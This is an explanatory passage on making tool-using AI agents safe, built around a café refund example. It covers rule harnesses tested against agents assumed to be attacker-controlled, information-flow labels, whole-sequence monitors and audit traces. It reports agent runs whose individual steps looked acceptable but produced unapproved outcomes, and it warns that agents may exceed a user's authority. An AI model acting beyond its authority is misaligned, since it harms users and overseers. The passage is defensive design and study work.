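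Sapien's more specific rules slightly reduced task success. Across four recent models, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than they did without rules. On Toolathlon, the success rate was within four percentage points of the rate without rules.

Both systems also slow the agent down. An open model took 44% longer per τ-bench task with Agent-C, and Sapien lengthened the average Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds. The relative delay was greater on short tasks, where writing the rule took up most of the time.

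To measure protection, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, then looked for any harmful sequence that the rule would allow. On AgentDojo, Sapien's rules blocked 93% to 95% of the attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of permitted tools. Across all 212 Toolathlon attacks, which mostly misused tools that the task needed, Sapien's rules blocked 65% and the list blocked 32%. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the content of a message or file. A rule can specify the insurer's address and require the right report, but a simple program can't detect a false claim in the covering letter.

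Standing rules work well for rare requests because they apply to skills, whatever the request is. The company can write a rule for `refund` before anyone reports a flood.

### Tracking where data came from

The rule against external email failed because it was based on what the assistant had read, not on what the assistant was about to send. Information-flow control tracks the data itself. The harness labels each piece of data and works out the labels for anything made from it.

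Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe labels that list who may read the data. When an agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. In the café example, the labels could be:

- Booking records: {owner}
- Sales report: {owner, insurer}
- A file made from both: {owner} ∩ {owner, insurer} = {owner}

The harness lets `email_file` send a file to the insurer only if the insurer is on that file's list of permitted recipients, so it sends the sales report but blocks the file with customers' names. The assistant doesn't have to recognise the danger, as long as somebody has labelled the data correctly.

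The language model is the weak point because anything it writes may depend on anything in its prompt. Once the model has read the booking records, the harness has to treat even a covering letter saying "please find the report attached" as if it might contain a customer's name, so it labels the letter {owner} and blocks it. Researchers call this label creep, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that it can continue until every piece of data carries every label, which makes the labels useless.

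One remedy is to keep sensitive data away from the main model. The harness stores the booking records under a name, such as `bookings`, and the model passes that name to `refund` without seeing the contents. But then the main model can't read the note about the cash repayment. A separate model call could read each note and return only "refund" or "hold back", which reveals very little about the customer.

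Another remedy is to divide the work between agents, so that the one writing to the insurer never sees a booking record.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated such arrangements without using language models. It measured the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or came after an agent had been exposed to it. Restricting the sensitive calls to particular agents reduced this share. Using more agents also reduced it, but the number of connections to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents.

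Labels spread least when agents that needed each other's results could communicate directly. In a 20-call task with five agents and four sensitive calls, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the affected share by about five percentage points. No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

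A person can authorise exceptions, but this brings back the problem of too many prompts. Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of prompts for labels that mark data as trusted or untrusted. If a user reads an email containing a 10-item to-do list and vouches for it, the agent can carry out all 10 items without asking the user to approve each call. The researchers don't offer the same shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on who will receive the data.

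Their agent, Prudentia, also takes the rules into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human approvals than FIDES, the system it builds on, and completed up to 9% more tasks without any approval.

Earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks than unprotected agents. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this comparison is unfair because the protected agent gets no human help, while the unprotected one acts as though a person had approved everything. The objection is reasonable, but the blocked tool calls would still be failures for a café owner who can't be reached during a flood.

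### Monitoring the whole sequence

A rule can catch only what somebody thought to forbid. Suppose the assistant refunds last week's bookings by mistake. Every booking exists, every amount is correct and the total is under the limit, so each call passes the rules. People can find the mistake only by comparing the sequence with the owner's request.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's run so far. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw sequences in which individual steps looked acceptable but led to an outcome nobody would have approved. It paused access and added the monitor, which can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

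OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how well the monitor would work elsewhere. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

For the café, the timing of the review matters as much as its accuracy. A monitor that reads the trace after all 84 calls is too late to prevent any damage, so the harness should run it before the refunds and again before the messages and the email. The monitor should also see the owner's original words, because an assistant that misread "this week" will probably repeat the mistake in its own summary.

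The payments company can't rely on the model's supplier to monitor the sequence. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic could examine calls from customers' own software only one at a time, because it has no reliable way to link them into sessions. The harness handles every call in order, so the monitor belongs there.

### Traces, responsibility and reversal

Three weeks later, the insurer may question the sales figure or a customer may complain about a missing refund. If the agent composed the sequence itself, the trace may be the only record of the procedure, whereas with a fixed workflow the company could read the procedure and work out what should have happened.

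A list of calls, inputs and results isn't enough to settle such a dispute. The trace should also include:

- the owner's request, and the exact plan or prompt that the owner approved
- the versions of the model, the skills and the rules at the time
- calls that the harness refused, and any alerts from the monitor
- the payment keys and confirmation numbers

The harness should write this record, prevent the agent from editing it, and restrict who can read it, since it will contain customers' names and payments. The model's stated reasons are useful, but they don't prove why it made a call.

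Data can be hard to follow even in a complete trace. If the assistant describes two customers as "the couple who booked the window table on Friday", a search for their names finds nothing. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built NeuroTaint, a tool that looks after the run for data that an agent has copied, paraphrased, used in a decision or carried into a later session through its memory. On 400 test scenarios, it traced data from source to destination substantially better than FIDES. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a similar aim for defences during a run, which is to track where information came from and whether it may influence a sensitive action.

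A good trace helps people identify the cause of a loss. If the owner approved £1,755 and the assistant paid £3,510, the assistant or the harness is at fault. If `sales_report` left out the tips, the skill is at fault. If the owner saw the supplier's name and approved the wrong one, the owner bears at least some responsibility. But clicking "approve" shouldn't make the owner responsible for something the screen never showed, such as customer names inside an attached file.

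The trace also helps the company correct mistakes. The confirmation numbers show which refunds went through, so the company can apply compensating actions only to the wrong ones. It can't unsend the email, but it can tell the insurer which file to delete and tell customers what the file contained.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *EU AI Act high-risk deadline moved to 2027. What didn't?* (Jeong, 2026) reports that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The law firm Kennedys' summary of the original proposal, *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, lists record-keeping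 and human oversight among the duties with new dates.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but a third-party summary, *EU AI Act FAQ*, says the Act's existing definitions cover them. A system that judges individual people's creditworthiness is high-risk under the Act, but an assistant that issues refunds and sends messages probably isn't.

An agent that combines skills can blur this distinction. Suppose the café owner asks which regular customers can safely be allowed to pay next month. The assistant could use `find_bookings` to read their payment histories and rank them by reliability. Nobody built the assistant to score credit, but this request comes close to using it that way.

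The EU AI Act relies heavily on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies, including the context and conditions. Providers assess a high-risk system's risks and test it against that purpose before selling it. This works well for a fixed workflow, but a provider has no complete list of uses to test for an assistant that handles unplanned requests.

A business can become responsible for the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. It isn't clear whether typing one unusual request would count as changing the purpose. The payments company could reduce the uncertainty by excluding credit decisions in its terms and configuring the harness to block them.

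Logging is a much better fit. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and a harness that keeps traces already does much of this. Providers and the businesses that use the systems generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The payments company may want to keep some longer, because an insurance dispute could easily last more than six months.

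Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of the tendency to trust automated output too much. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a stream of permission prompts wouldn't achieve this, even if a person clicked on every one. A stop button wouldn't be enough either if the agent can make all its refunds before anyone can press it.

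In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which supervises brokerage firms in the United States, warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and carry out tasks with so many steps that the results are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and data, record their actions, restrict what they can do and decide where a person should be involved. The report creates no new legal duties, and it doesn't cover a payments company that isn't a broker. It leaves each firm to decide where a person should step in, which is difficult when the firm doesn't know the sequence in advance.
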